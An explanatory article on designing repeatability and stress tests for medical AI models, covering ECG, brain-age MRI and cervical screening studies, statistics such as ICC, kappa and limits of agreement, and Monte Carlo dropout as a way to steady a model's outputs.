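# Stress tests and repeatability tests for AI models in healthcare: how to design them and what they reveal

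## What stress tests and repeatability tests measure

Stress tests and repeatability tests measure how steady a medical AI model is. A repeatability test runs the model on the same patient again under the same conditions and measures how much its output changes. A stress test deliberately changes something, such as the scanner, the wording of a question or the person using the equipment, and measures the effect on the outputs, their accuracy, or the decisions people make with them.

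A hospital in Tokyo took two recordings of a 63-year-old man's heart's electrical activity (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) within four minutes. A commercially available ECG machine with a built-in AI program graded each recording for the likelihood that he already had paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that comes and goes and that a short recording often misses. The program grades this likelihood as low, middle-low, middle-high or high. It graded his first recording middle-high and his second low, though whether he had the condition cannot have changed in between. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions* (Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues, 2026) reports on such pairs from 149 patients. The grade stayed the same in 73 of them (49%), moved by one step in 69 and moved by two steps in seven.

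When Hamada and colleagues ran 60 stored recordings through the program again, every grade was the same as before. The changes in grade therefore came from small differences in the signal between recordings. The researchers looked for a pattern in which patients' grades changed and found little. Standard ECG measurements did not differ significantly between patients whose grade stayed the same and those whose grade jumped, so a cardiologist could not have spotted the unstable cases from those measurements. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood* (2026), a later study of the same system, used one ECG per patient and lists this as a limitation, since a single recording cannot show whether a patient's grade is stable.

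### Repeatability, reproducibility and robustness

The vocabulary comes from medical imaging. *Repeatability* is how closely measurements agree when they are repeated on the same person under the same conditions. For an MRI measurement, that means the same scanner and an identical protocol, according to *DCE-MRI, DW-MRI, and MRS in Cancer*. *Reproducibility* is how closely measurements agree when the conditions differ in a way the testers chose beforehand, such as a different scanner, site or operator. The clearest evidence on either comes from test-retest data, which are two or more recordings or images of the same patient taken close enough together that the disease has not changed.

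A model can do well on repeatability and badly on reproducibility. In *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues (2025) scanned 30 people with multiple sclerosis and 10 healthy volunteers twice in each of three MRI machines, all within four hours. Three publicly available AI models then estimated each person's "brain age", which doctors could compare with the person's real age as a sign of damage from disease. For one model, DeepBrainNet, two estimates had to differ by more than 2.4 years to stand out from measurement error when they came from the same scanner, and by more than 22.7 years when they came from different scanners. This threshold rose from 2.1 to 6.6 years for the second model and from 3.2 to 5.6 years for the third. A repeatability test alone would have ranked DeepBrainNet above the third model, even though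 DeepBrainNet's threshold across scanners was about four times as high.

*Robustness* is a model's ability to keep its performance when its inputs or conditions of use vary. Measuring it usually involves accuracy, whereas repeatability and reproducibility concern only how close the outputs are to one another. Researchers use the word loosely. Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, counted both repeatability and good performance on data unlike the training data as robustness. Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra, in *Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis*, grouped accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility under "technical robustness". A hospital therefore learns very little from a claim that a model is robust unless it knows which condition the testers varied and what they measured.

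Repeating a test under "the same conditions" can mean running the model again on the same file, or on a new photograph, scan or recording of the same patient. Most image models are deterministic, so the same digital image gives the same output every time, and repeating the file provides almost no evidence about patients. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026), a review of AI models that read dental X-rays, calls this "deterministic repeatability" and notes that none of the studies it covers tested a second X-ray of the same patient. Photographing, scanning or recording the patient again also tests every step before the model, which is where the Tokyo variation came from.

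General-purpose AI models are an exception because they can give different answers to the same input. In *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography* (2026), one such model estimated the volume of fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Its consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.99 within a session and 0.88 between sessions. Even resubmitting the same file can therefore reveal variation in these models, and the tester has to decide whether a new session counts as the same conditions.

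### Accuracy, external validation and rerunning the code

A model can be repeatable and still be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues worked with a model that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. To adapt it to a new phone, they retrained it on photographs of increasing numbers of women taken with that phone, and tested each version on the same 230 women. A version trained with 13 precancer patients from the new phone (and twice as many in each of the other two classes) misclassified 65.7% of the women, but it never classified one photograph of a woman as normal and another of her as precancer or cancer. The version trained with 70 precancer patients misclassified only 27.8% of the women but made that kind of split in 1.9% of pairs, so it scored slightly worse on this measure of repeatability despite being much more accurate.

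A repeatability test subtracts one output from another, so any error common to both disappears. Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, show formally that test-retest data cannot identify a constant bias, and that finding one requires measuring something with a known true value, such as a phantom (an object built to be scanned). Measuring accuracy therefore requires a reference standard, the best available determination of the correct answer. A hospital can run a repeatability test on its own patients without one, so it doesn't have to wait for biopsies or follow-up.

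External validation means testing a model on data from outside its development, typically another hospital's patients. The equipment, staff, mix of disease and often the reference standard all change at once. This creates a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. If accuracy drops, external validation alone cannot show which change caused the drop. Ahmed and colleagues separated the effects of a new phone and a new country by adding new-phone photographs from five countries to the training data and testing on a sixth, Bolivia. They found that the change of phone mattered more than the change of country.

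More recently, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) compared an AI system's case scores, which are higher for suspicious mammograms, across three makes of machine. After statistical adjustment for age, breast density, family history and other differences between the women, the average score was about 6 on Philips machines and about 16 on both Siemens and GE machines. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but different women were scanned on different machines, and adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Bos and colleagues avoided this problem by scanning each volunteer in all three scanners. However, their sample was 40 people at one centre, which cannot establish how well a brain-age model works on patients elsewhere, so external validation is still needed.

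Computational reproducibility is a third property, and it causes confusion because it shares a name with the imaging term. *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation* (Renard, Guedria and colleagues, 2020) adopted the US National Academies' definition, which is getting consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods and conditions of analysis. In imaging, by contrast, reproducibility requires the conditions to change. Computational reproducibility is not guaranteed, because training a neural network involves random steps and some operations on graphics processors do not give identical results every time, so two teams following the same procedure can end up with different models. Rerunning the code and getting the published result confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show what happens when a patient is scanned again.

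Recent papers use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" interchangeably. Hamada and colleagues call their four-minute comparison "reproducibility", although it is repeatability by the imaging definitions. *Intra-Individual Variability of Myocardial Blood Flow and Flow Reserve* (2026), a study of repeated heart scans, assesses "reproducibility" with a statistic called the repeatability coefficient. It is safest to ignore the label and look at what the researchers held fixed.

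### The FUTURE-AI recommendation

The broadest call for these tests comes from *FUTURE-AI*, a guideline that Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in February 2025. A group of 117 experts from 50 countries developed its 30 recommendations for trustworthy medical AI over two years, through eight rounds of drafting, surveys and meetings. In the final vote, every recommendation passed with less than 5% disagreement. The guideline is advice for developers and is separate from regulators' requirements.

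Three of the recommendations concern robustness. Developers should first list the variations that might affect the tool in real use, then train on data that represent them. The third recommendation is to evaluate robustness, for example with stress tests and repeatability tests, under conditions that reflect real clinical practice. Lekadir and colleagues list variations related to data, equipment, technician, clinician, patient and centre. They mark the third recommendation "highly recommended" for both research prototypes and tools ready for deployment, whereas many of the others get that rating only for deployment. Evaluation on external data is a separate recommendation under a different principle, so external validation alone does not cover robustness.

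A table of practical steps divides the testing by where the variation comes from:

- Real variations. The examples are test-retest datasets and datasets from several equipment vendors.
- Simulated variations. Here the tester alters the inputs artificially, for example by adding noise or blurring an image. Such a change is a perturbation: a controlled alteration that should leave the correct answer as it was, unless the tester states otherwise.
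- Variations in end users, such as different technicians or annotators.

The same table also tells developers to evaluate any fix they apply afterwards, such as training on deliberately altered images.

The guideline prescribes no method, and it gives no number of repeats, severity of blur, preferred statistic or acceptance criterion (a limit, fixed before testing, that the result must meet). Lekadir and colleagues describe themselves as "consciously avoiding the imposition of specific techniques", because medical uses differ too much and standards for many of the recommendations do not exist yet. The panel had already dropped draft recommendations that drew heavy criticism, many of them because they prescribed particular methods. For fairness between groups of patients, the table does give an example of a numerical criterion (a difference between −0.1 and 0.1 on one fairness measure), but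 the robustness rows have nothing comparable. A developer could repeat ten scans, report one statistic that makes the model look good, and truthfully say that they had followed the recommendation.

### What goes into one output

The statistics all rest on a simple model of where an output comes from. In words:

output = patient's true level + condition effect + repeat error

In the symbols that Ye and colleagues use, for patient *i*, condition *j* and repeat *k*:

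Yᵢⱼₖ = Xᵢ + γⱼ + δᵢₖ

X is the patient's true level. The condition effect γ is the amount a particular scanner, site or operator adds to every patient's result. The repeat error δ varies from one repeat to the next and averages to zero. Ye and colleagues wrote this for physical quantities that have a true level, such as the fat content of a liver. An AI risk score doesn't measure a quantity of this kind, so X is best read as the model's average score for that patient over endless repeats under reference conditions. This average may still be far from the patient's real risk.

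A repeatability test holds the condition fixed and estimates the size of δ. Reproducibility involves both γ and δ. Bos and colleagues found that the typical error of a DeepBrainNet estimate was 0.87 years within a scanner and 8.17 years across scanners. These errors combine as squares, so repeat error accounts for 0.76 of a total of 66.7, and the scanner accounts for the rest, roughly 99%. Averaging three scans of each patient from the same machine would therefore have barely reduced the total error.

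Ye and colleagues also include an interaction term for conditions that affect some patients more than others. Suppose a new scanner raises half the patients' scores by ten points and lowers the other half's by ten. The average shift is zero even though every patient's score has changed, so a stress test that reports only the average would miss the changes.

Under this model, a stress test needs a repeatability test beside it. If a tester changes the scanner and compares the two outputs, the difference includes the effect of the change plus the repeat error in both measurements. Hamada and colleagues recorded 30 people under standard and altered conditions and measured agreement with weighted kappa, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Two standard recordings taken about 15 minutes apart, with nothing moved, gave a kappa of only 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to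 0.77). Moving the chest electrodes down by one rib space gave 0.33 against the standard recording (0.02 to 0.59), and the two intervals largely overlap. Moving all four limb electrodes onto the torso gave 0.69, which is higher than the kappa with nothing moved and hard to explain except by chance. Hamada and colleagues conclude that shifting the chest electrodes influenced the risk estimate, and cite frequent jumps of two or three grades. They may well be right, but the kappas from 30 people do not separate that effect from ordinary repeat error.

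### The measures, worked through on five patients

Suppose an AI model scores five patients' risk from 0 to 100, then scores each patient again from a new scan an hour later. Doctors treat anyone who scores 55 or more.

| Patient | First score | Second score | Difference | Difference squared | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | +4 | 16 | no, no |
| B | 62 | 60 | −2 | 4 | yes, yes |
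| C | 51 | 57 | +6 | 36 | no, yes |
| D | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | no, no |
| E | 75 | 71 | −4 | 16 | yes, yes |

**Within-subject standard deviation.** This is the typical spread of repeated outputs for one unchanged patient, and so an estimate of the size of δ. With two measurements for each of *n* patients, and *d* standing for each patient's difference:

within-subject SD = √(Σd² / 2n)

The formula includes a 2 because each difference contains the errors from two repeats. The squared differences add up to 72, so the within-subject variance is 72/(2 × 5) = 7.2, and its square root is 2.68 points. This estimate is rough because it uses only five patients, and the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 6.6 points.

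**Repeatability coefficient.** Two repeat outputs for an unchanged patient should differ by less than this 95% of the time.

repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × within-subject SD ≈ 2.77 × within-subject SD

The repeatability coefficient here is 2.77 × 2.68, or about 7.4 points. Bos and colleagues call the same quantity the smallest detectable change. Its main use is to separate real change from noise. *Multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging for radiotherapy response evaluation* (2025), a pilot study of tumours under radiotherapy, reports a within-subject SD of 0.06 across repeated baseline scans for one MRI measure of water movement in tissue. That gives a coefficient of 0.17, which the researchers used as the threshold for calling a change real.

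Repeat error can affect treatment decisions. Patient C's score rose by 6 points, which put it over the treatment threshold. But repeat error alone can produce a change of 7.4 points, so the rise does not show that C got worse.

When the error grows with the size of the measurement, a percentage is more suitable than a fixed number of points. The usual choice is the within-subject coefficient of variation, which is the within-subject SD divided by the mean. But percentages exaggerate small differences when the measurements are near zero. *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* (2026) gives the example of calcium in the heart's arteries going from 3 to 9 cubic millimetres, a relative difference of 200% but a trivial amount of calcium.

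**Limits of agreement.** These mark the range that should hold 95% of the differences between paired measurements.

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × SD of the differences

In the example the mean difference is +0.8 and the SD of the differences is 4.15, so the limits are −7.3 and +8.9. Unlike the repeatability coefficient, the limits show the direction of the differences. They suit a comparison of two scanners because the mean difference estimates how much higher one scanner reads than the other, and the width shows how much individual patients' differences vary around that mean. Some researchers, including those who ran the heart-scan study mentioned earlier, calculate the repeatability coefficient as 1.96 times the SD of the differences. For these five patients that gives 8.1 instead of 7.4, because the formula subtracts the mean difference first and divides by *n* − 1. The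 gap shrinks in larger samples unless scores drift between the first and second measurement.

A correlation coefficient cannot replace any of these. If the second score were always exactly 20 points above the first, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the two scores agreed poorly.

**Flip rate.** This is the share of cases whose predicted class or recommended action changes between repeats or conditions.

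flip rate = cases that change class / all cases

Only C crosses the threshold, so the flip rate is one in five, or 20%. This is the easiest measure to explain to a doctor, but it depends heavily on where the threshold is. If repeat error is normally distributed with an SD of 2.68, a patient whose true level is exactly 55 will flip half the time, however good the scanner. A patient 2.7 points away will flip about 27% of the time, and one 5.4 points away about 4%. The same model with the same error will therefore produce far more flips in a clinic full of borderline patients than in a screening programme full of healthy people.

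Comparing averages does not reveal how many individual results have flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compared a fixed AI system's outputs with human readers' judgements under two reading conditions. Agreement was 54.7% in both. Among 5,188 cases where the same reader judged the same item under both conditions, 515 agreed with the AI only under the first condition and 503 only under the second, so agreement had flipped in 19.6% of cases. Only the readers' judgements changed in that study, but a model's results can flip in the same way. Its accuracy can be identical on scans of the same patients taken on Monday and Tuesday, even if it is wrong about different patients each day.

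**Intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).** This is the share of total variance that comes from real differences between patients.

ICC = variance of true levels / (variance of true levels + within-subject variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) runs from 0 to 1, and many papers describe anything above 0.9 as excellent. But the ICC also depends on how much the patients differ from one another. With the within-subject variance of 7.2 from the example, the ICC is 225 / (225 + 7.2) = 0.97 in a group of patients whose true levels have a standard deviation of 15, and 16 / (16 + 7.2) = 0.69 in a group where that standard deviation is 4. The model, the scanner and the unsteadiness of each patient's score are the same in both groups. This is why Ye and colleagues insist that the people in the study must be representative of the population in which doctors will use the measurement.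 A developer who recruits some very sick patients and some very healthy ones will get a high ICC almost regardless of how steady the model's scores are.

A high ICC can also occur with many flips. In *Repeatability of AI-based, automatic measurement of vertebral and cardiovascular imaging biomarkers*, Hamelink, van Tuinen and colleagues (2025) used AI software to measure coronary calcium on two chest CT scans of the same people, taken about four months apart. The ICC was 0.973, yet when they sorted 520 people into four risk categories, 98 (18.8%) fell into a different category on the second scan. Most of the changes were around the lowest cut-off, and 40 of the 107 people who started in the bottom category moved up. The ICC was so high partly because calcium volumes range from almost nothing to many hundreds of cubic millimetres. Small errors barely affect the ICC across that range, but they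 can move a person across a cut-off of 10. Some of the change may have been real, since four months is a long gap, though Hamelink and colleagues assumed that it was not. They had also excluded about one in seven people because the software had visibly mis-traced their calcium on either scan, and a hospital that does not check every tracing would miss such errors.

Two versions of the ICC are in common use, and they can give very different results. An ICC for absolute agreement counts a systematic offset between conditions as error, while an ICC for consistency ignores it. If one scanner made every brain look exactly ten years younger than another scanner did, the consistency ICC would still be a perfect 1. Bos and colleagues used absolute agreement within scanners and consistency between them, so their between-scanner ICCs, which were as low as 0.61 for DeepBrainNet, ignore any constant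 offset between scanners.

**Weighted kappa** measures agreement beyond chance on ordered grades, such as low, middle and high, and penalises larger disagreements more.

weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ *w* × observed count) / (Σ *w* × count expected by chance)

The sums run over every combination of first and second grade. With linear weights, the weight *w* is the number of steps between the two grades, so it is zero when they match. With quadratic weights, *w* is that number squared, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

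The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*, an earlier study from the same line of work as Ahmed and colleagues', reports results for 920 women whose cervix was photographed twice on the same phone at one visit. The model gave 722 women the same class both times. Another 175 moved by one class and 23 moved by two, between normal and precancer, for a flip rate of 21.5%. Chance alone would have produced about 375 one-step disagreements and 203 two-step ones. Linear weights count each two-step disagreement twice, which gives a kappa of 1 − 221/782 = 0.72, matching the published figure. Kappa is 0.78 with quadratic weights and 0.66 with no weighting.

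In 2026, Hamada and colleagues also reported a weighted kappa of 0.72 for their 149 pairs of ECGs. They used quadratic weights and four grades instead of three, and 51% of their patients changed grade.

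## Repeat images from one visit: testing four kinds of image classifier

Model scores can swing between photographs, as they do between ECG recordings. A model for detecting cervical precancer gave one photograph a score of 0.01 (almost certainly normal) and another photograph of the same cervix, from the same visit, a score of 0.98 (almost certainly precancer). The woman did have a precancerous lesion, so a clinic that took only the first photograph might have sent her home.

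Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues open *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (2022) with this pair. They measured how much outputs vary in each of four medical tasks and tested Monte Carlo dropout, a remedy that takes fairly little effort to apply. A first version, *Monte Carlo dropout increases model repeatability* (2021), covered three of the tasks. The researchers later added the fourth, knee X-rays, because that dataset is public.

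### Four tasks and four kinds of model

| Task | Classes | Images | What counted as a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening | normal, grey zone, precancer or cancer | 3,509 photographs of 1,760 women | two photographs from one session |
| Breast density | four, from fatty to extremely dense | 108,230 mammograms of 21,729 patients | all of a patient's mammogram views |
| Retinopathy of prematurity (abnormal retinal vessels in babies born early) | normal, pre-plus, plus | 5,511 photographs of the retina | three different views of the retina |
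| Knee osteoarthritis | five grades, from none to severe | 18,926 X-rays of 3,017 patients | the same X-ray, flipped left to right |

Only the cervical photographs are test-retest data in the strict sense. Mammogram views show the tissue from different angles, so some of the variation between them is real. The retinal models were trained on one view, centred on the back of the eye, and the test added two views absent from training, which makes it partly a stress test. The knee test is the easiest of the four because it used a flipped copy of the same X-ray instead of a second X-ray, and the models had been trained on flipped images. Lemay and colleagues cite an earlier chest X-ray study in which blurring or sharpening an image changed a model's outputs more than a change of position did.

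For each task they trained four kinds of model:

- A binary model sorts images into two groups, such as normal and precancer, and outputs one probability.
- A multi-class model outputs a probability for every class but ignores their order, so in training it counts confusing "none" with "severe" as no worse than confusing "none" with "doubtful".
- An ordinal model respects the order by answering a chain of yes-or-no questions about whether the disease is beyond each grade.
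- A regression model outputs a single number on the severity scale, which the researchers then cut into equal stretches to get classes.

To compare them, the researchers turned every output into a severity score. For a multi-class model, the score is the average of the class numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If a cervical model gives normal (0) a probability of 0.2, grey zone (1) 0.5 and precancer (2) 0.3, the score is (0 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.3) = 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

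The cervical models used a DenseNet and the others used ResNets. These two standard families of neural network differ in how they pass information between layers.

### Monte Carlo dropout, step by step

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step the computer switches off a random part of the network, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one feature of the training images. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends and use the whole network. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

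1. Train the network with dropout. Lemay and colleagues switched off each channel (a map of where one visual feature appears) with a probability of 10% or 20%, depending on the task.
2. Give the trained network an image, with a random set of channels switched off, and record the output.
3. Run the same image again with a different random set switched off. They did this 50 times per image.
4. Average the 50 outputs and use the average as the prediction.

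Gal and Ghahramani proposed the method in 2016 to estimate a network's uncertainty from the spread of its outputs, while Lemay and colleagues were interested in the average. The method takes more computing time because every image needs many runs instead of one, but for the multi-class models they tested, repeatability stopped improving after about 20 runs.

### Before and after

In the table below, each arrow points from the result without dropout to the result with Monte Carlo dropout. A patient counts as flipped if the model assigned images from one visit to different classes. The limits of agreement are percentages of the possible score range.

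| Task | Model | Flip rate | Limits of agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervix | binary | 23% → 13% | 68% → 33% | 73% → 75% |
| | three-class | 38% → 24% | 50% → 22% | 47% → 52% |
| | ordinal | 37% → 28% | 51% → 29% | 47% → 49% |
| | regression | 31% → 19% | 29% → 16% | 44% → 43% |
| Breast | binary | 22% → 19% | 58% → 48% | 84% → 85% |
| | four-class | 54% → 45% | 33% → 30% | 69% → 71% |
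| | ordinal | 52% → 44% | 33% → 29% | 68% → 69% |
| | regression | 39% → 40% | 21% → 21% | 70% → 67% |
| Retina | binary | 31% → 25% | 88% → 55% | 81% → 85% |
| | three-class | 23% → 23% | 48% → 39% | 85% → 85% |
| | ordinal | 31% → 29% | 40% → 34% | 82% → 83% |
| | regression | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% | 86% → 79% |
| Knee | binary | 5% → 2% | 27% → 11% | 95% → 95% |
| | five-class | 25% → 10% | 22% → 7% | 69% → 72% |
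| | ordinal | 15% → 8% | 19% → 7% | 54% → 56% |
| | regression | 19% → 14% | 16% → 7% | 70% → 61% |

Excluding regression, the limits of agreement narrowed by an average of 16 percentage points and the flip rate fell by an average of 7. Without the artificial knee pairs, the averages are similar, at 17 and 7 points. Flip rates are hard to compare across tasks because a patient with five mammograms has more chances of an inconsistent classification than a woman with two photographs, and a scale with four classes has more boundaries to cross than one with two.

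The more repeatable models were not necessarily accurate. The three cervical classes were almost equal in size, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, while the three-class model with Monte Carlo dropout was right 52% of the time.

Dropout had mixed effects on the regression models, which were already among the most repeatable without it. The cervical model clearly improved according to the paper's results table, although the discussion lists cervical screening among the tasks where regression did not benefit. The retinal model's flip rate rose from 16% to 47%, while its limits of agreement stayed at 33%. Lemay and colleagues attribute the limited benefit for regression to models already being near the limit of repeatability, but that cannot explain why the retinal flip rate nearly tripled. Dropout may have shifted many babies' scores towards a cut-off, where the same amount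 of variation causes more flips.

The size of the gains is uncertain for two reasons. The "before" models were trained without dropout, so the comparison measures the combined effect of a change in training and the averaging afterwards. The researchers also trained each model only once, and the published confidence intervals do not cover the variation that retraining could produce. On the five-class knee task, the remedy did reduce the flip rate in both network families, by 9 points for DenseNet and 15 for ResNet, but that comparison used flipped X-rays.

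### Why borderline patients gain most

Training penalizes a classifier for an output of 0.5 whichever answer is right, so the network learns to push the scores of borderline images towards 0 or 1. A small difference in lighting or angle can then determine whether a borderline image scores near 0 or near 1. On a plot of the difference between two repeat images' scores against their average, the points form an arch, because pairs that average near 0 or 1 agree, while pairs that average 0.5 often have one score near 0 and one near 1.

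As an invented example, suppose a binary model without dropout scores two photographs of a borderline cervix 0.05 and 0.95. With dropout on, 30 of the 50 runs on the first photograph give 0.1 and 20 give 0.9, for an average of 0.42. On the second photograph, 22 runs give 0.1 and 28 give 0.9, for an average of 0.55. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.90 to 0.13. For a plainly healthy cervix, all 50 runs would give something close to 0 for both photographs, so dropout could do little to narrow the gap.

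If the cut-off is 0.5, the invented patient's classification still flips between the two images. Averaging replaces two confident, contradictory scores with two similar, uncertain ones, which is probably why the limits of agreement improved so much more than the flip rate. That change helps only if somebody looks at the scores.

Lemay and colleagues found that averaging left the range of predicted scores about the same, so it did not simply pull all the scores towards the middle. The probabilities also became better calibrated, meaning that they more closely matched how often the disease was present.

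Later work suggests that the in-between scores contain real information. Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, trained models on coarse labels for the retinal, knee and breast tasks, then compared their scores with finer measurements. For the retinal photographs, the finer measurements were five experts' ratings from 1 to 9, while the models were trained on only three classes. Monte Carlo dropout brought the scores closer to the finer measurements. The same group did this work with largely the same data, so it is not an independent replication.

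A separate team, Damiano, Lanzarone and colleagues (2025), applied the method to outlining organs instead of classifying images in *The impact of uncertainty estimation on radiomic segmentation reproducibility and scan–rescan repeatability*. They used kidney MRI from ten people, each scanned five times with repositioning in between. They ran the network 50 times per image and measured the kidney only where enough of the runs agreed that it was kidney. The number of shape and texture measurements they classed as repeatable rose from 24 to 70 out of 105. That result is for the best of four methods, which also used a new training formula, and it is rough because the study had only ten people. Agreement between automatic and hand-drawn outlines did not improve consistently.

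### Choosing a cervical screening model by its repeatability

In *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening* (2023), Ahmed, Befano and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lemay's, made repeatability the first test a model had to pass. They wanted a model that could sort women who test positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancer, by their risk of precancer. They had 17,013 photographs of 9,462 women, and trained many models with different architectures, training formulas, ways of handling unequal class sizes, and uses of dropout.

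In the first stage, they used quadratic weighted kappa to measure how well each model's classes agreed across paired photographs. They then eliminated the design choices with the worst agreement, which removed every model without dropout. Average kappa was 0.66 without dropout, 0.73 with dropout in training only, and 0.76 with Monte Carlo dropout. More than half of the gain therefore came from using dropout in training, and a clinic with a slow computer could keep that part without running each image 50 times for Monte Carlo dropout.

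The second stage removed choices that led to poor accuracy, especially calling precancer normal or the reverse. The third ranked the surviving models by how much they added to what a woman's HPV type already indicates about her risk. Finally, Ahmed and colleagues checked the top ten on photographs that they had held back. They also retrained the winning design as a binary model and without Monte Carlo dropout, and tested all four versions on the held-back photographs:

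| Model | Limits of agreement | Women called normal on one photograph and precancer on another | Precancer called normal | Normal called precancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62% | 12.5% | 32.2% | 20.7% |
| Binary, Monte Carlo | 37% | 11.1% | 26.9% | 25.6% |
| Three-class | 47% | 0.95% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Three-class, Monte Carlo (the winner) | 24% | 0.69% | 5.9% | 4.2% |

The comparison overstates how much better the three-class models are. Every mistake by a binary model confuses normal with precancer, but a three-class model can put a woman whose result is uncertain in the grey zone, where she counts in none of the last three columns. Those women still need further examination. The grey zone may well be the right way to handle them, but it leaves some of the errors out of those columns.

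Neither of the two binary models is clearly better. The one with Monte Carlo dropout gave steadier scores and missed fewer precancers, but it raised more false alarms, and its overall misclassification rate was higher (25.7% versus 21.8%). The choice between them depends on how harmful a missed precancer is compared with an unnecessary examination, which repeatability statistics don't measure.

The random switching also stops the same file from giving exactly the same output each time. Ahmed and colleagues reran two of their models 20 times and found that this hardly mattered, because the predicted class stayed the same for most images.

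Because the researchers put repeatability first, they discarded one architecture and two training formulas before looking at their accuracy. A slightly less repeatable design might have caught more precancers, but they limited this risk by dropping only the options with clearly the worst repeatability.

The cervical work has since moved into a field study called PAVE. Its protocol, *Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study*, includes retraining the classifier for a new camera and developing a second model to flag poor photographs. A 2026 review, *Clinical Impact of HPV Self-Sampling and Molecular Biomarkers on Cervical Cancer Screening*, calls the approach promising but notes that nobody has yet reported a prospective comparison in an organised screening programme.

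### When an ICC of 0.994 still leaves several years of error

The cervical researchers reported several statistics side by side. A single statistic can make a model look much more repeatable. For example, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Infancy to Aging*, built a model that estimates brain age from MRI scans of people aged 0 to 96. On repeat scans its ICC was 0.994, which they describe as approaching near-perfect agreement, but the standard deviation of the differences between first and second estimates was 1.71 years (their table gives no unit, but they define each difference as one predicted age minus another).

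If the differences are normally distributed, 95% of them fall within 1.96 × 1.71 = 3.4 years either side of the average difference of −0.5 years. A healthy person's second estimate could be almost four years older than the first, or almost three years younger, with no change in the brain. A doctor who rescans a patient after a year to look for faster ageing would be looking for a change smaller than this random variation.

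Measured in years, this model is no steadier than the three public models that Bos and colleagues tested, whose thresholds for repeat scans on one machine ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 years. The comparison is rough because the people and scanning conditions differed.

Here again, the wide spread between people inflates the ICC. With this much error, an ICC of 0.994 implies that true levels have a standard deviation of about 16 years. In a memory clinic where the standard deviation was 4 years, the same model would have an ICC of 0.92. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the ICC mainly measures whether people keep their rank order.

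Their simplest comparison model still had an ICC of 0.976, although its differences had a standard deviation of 3.51 years, about twice as large. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from the same university, report another model in *A Lightweight ScaleDense–Transformer Framework with Auxiliary Quantum-Inspired Bottleneck Module*, with an ICC of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 1.78 years. A simpler version had an ICC of 0.993 and a standard deviation of 2.05 years. Anyone choosing by ICC would see almost no difference between the two, although the simpler version's standard deviation is 15% larger.

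The 3.4-year figure may not describe the typical person. Zhu and colleagues also averaged each person's own standard deviation and got 0.56 years, less than the 0.7 to 1.0 years (depending on the formula) expected from a normal distribution. Most people's two estimates were probably close and a few people's were far apart, but nobody can tell from one scan who those few are.

### A model that gives everyone the same answer

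The main objection to all these tests is that a useless model can pass them. A model that calls every woman normal misses every cancer, but its flip rate and limits of agreement are both zero.

Kappa and the ICC give some protection, because they compare the disagreement between repeats with the variation between patients. For a constant output, both formulas become zero divided by zero, so both scores are undefined. A nearly constant model can do badly on kappa. Suppose a model calls two women out of 100 precancerous on their first photographs, and two different women on their second. The flip rate is only 4%, but agreement is no better than chance, so kappa is about zero.

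Real models drift in this direction. When Ahmed and colleagues increased one setting in a training formula, the limits of agreement narrowed, but so did the range of scores, and the model separated the classes less well. They also trained models without correcting for the large number of normal women in their data. After adjustment for other design choices, those models had a repeatability kappa within 0.02 of the best, so they passed the first stage. But they misclassified a median of 41% of precancers as normal, and the second stage eliminated these models.

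In the 2024 follow-up, Ahmed and colleagues ran the winning model, without retraining, on photographs from a new phone camera. Its ability to separate normal women from the rest fell from 0.88 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it did not call a single photograph normal. It therefore could not call one photograph from a visit normal and another precancer, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only those disagreements. The limits of agreement widened from 24% to 36% of the score range. The researchers describe repeatability as relatively unaffected, which understates an increase of half, but a tester who saw only the 36% would have had little idea how badly the model was failing.

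Repeatability must be read together with accuracy, and Lemay and colleagues call for reporting both, but plain accuracy isn't always enough. In their retinal dataset, 82% of the images were normal, so a model that called every baby normal would be about 82% accurate with no flips. It would score better on both measures than their regression model with Monte Carlo dropout, which had 79% accuracy and 47% flips, yet it would miss every baby who needed treatment. Repeatability therefore has to be reported with a measure that reveals this failure, such as the error rate in each class or kappa against the reference standard. The constant model would have a kappa of zero, while the eight retinal models scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

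## Skin, retinal and kidney models that do well on ordinary tests and fail under stress

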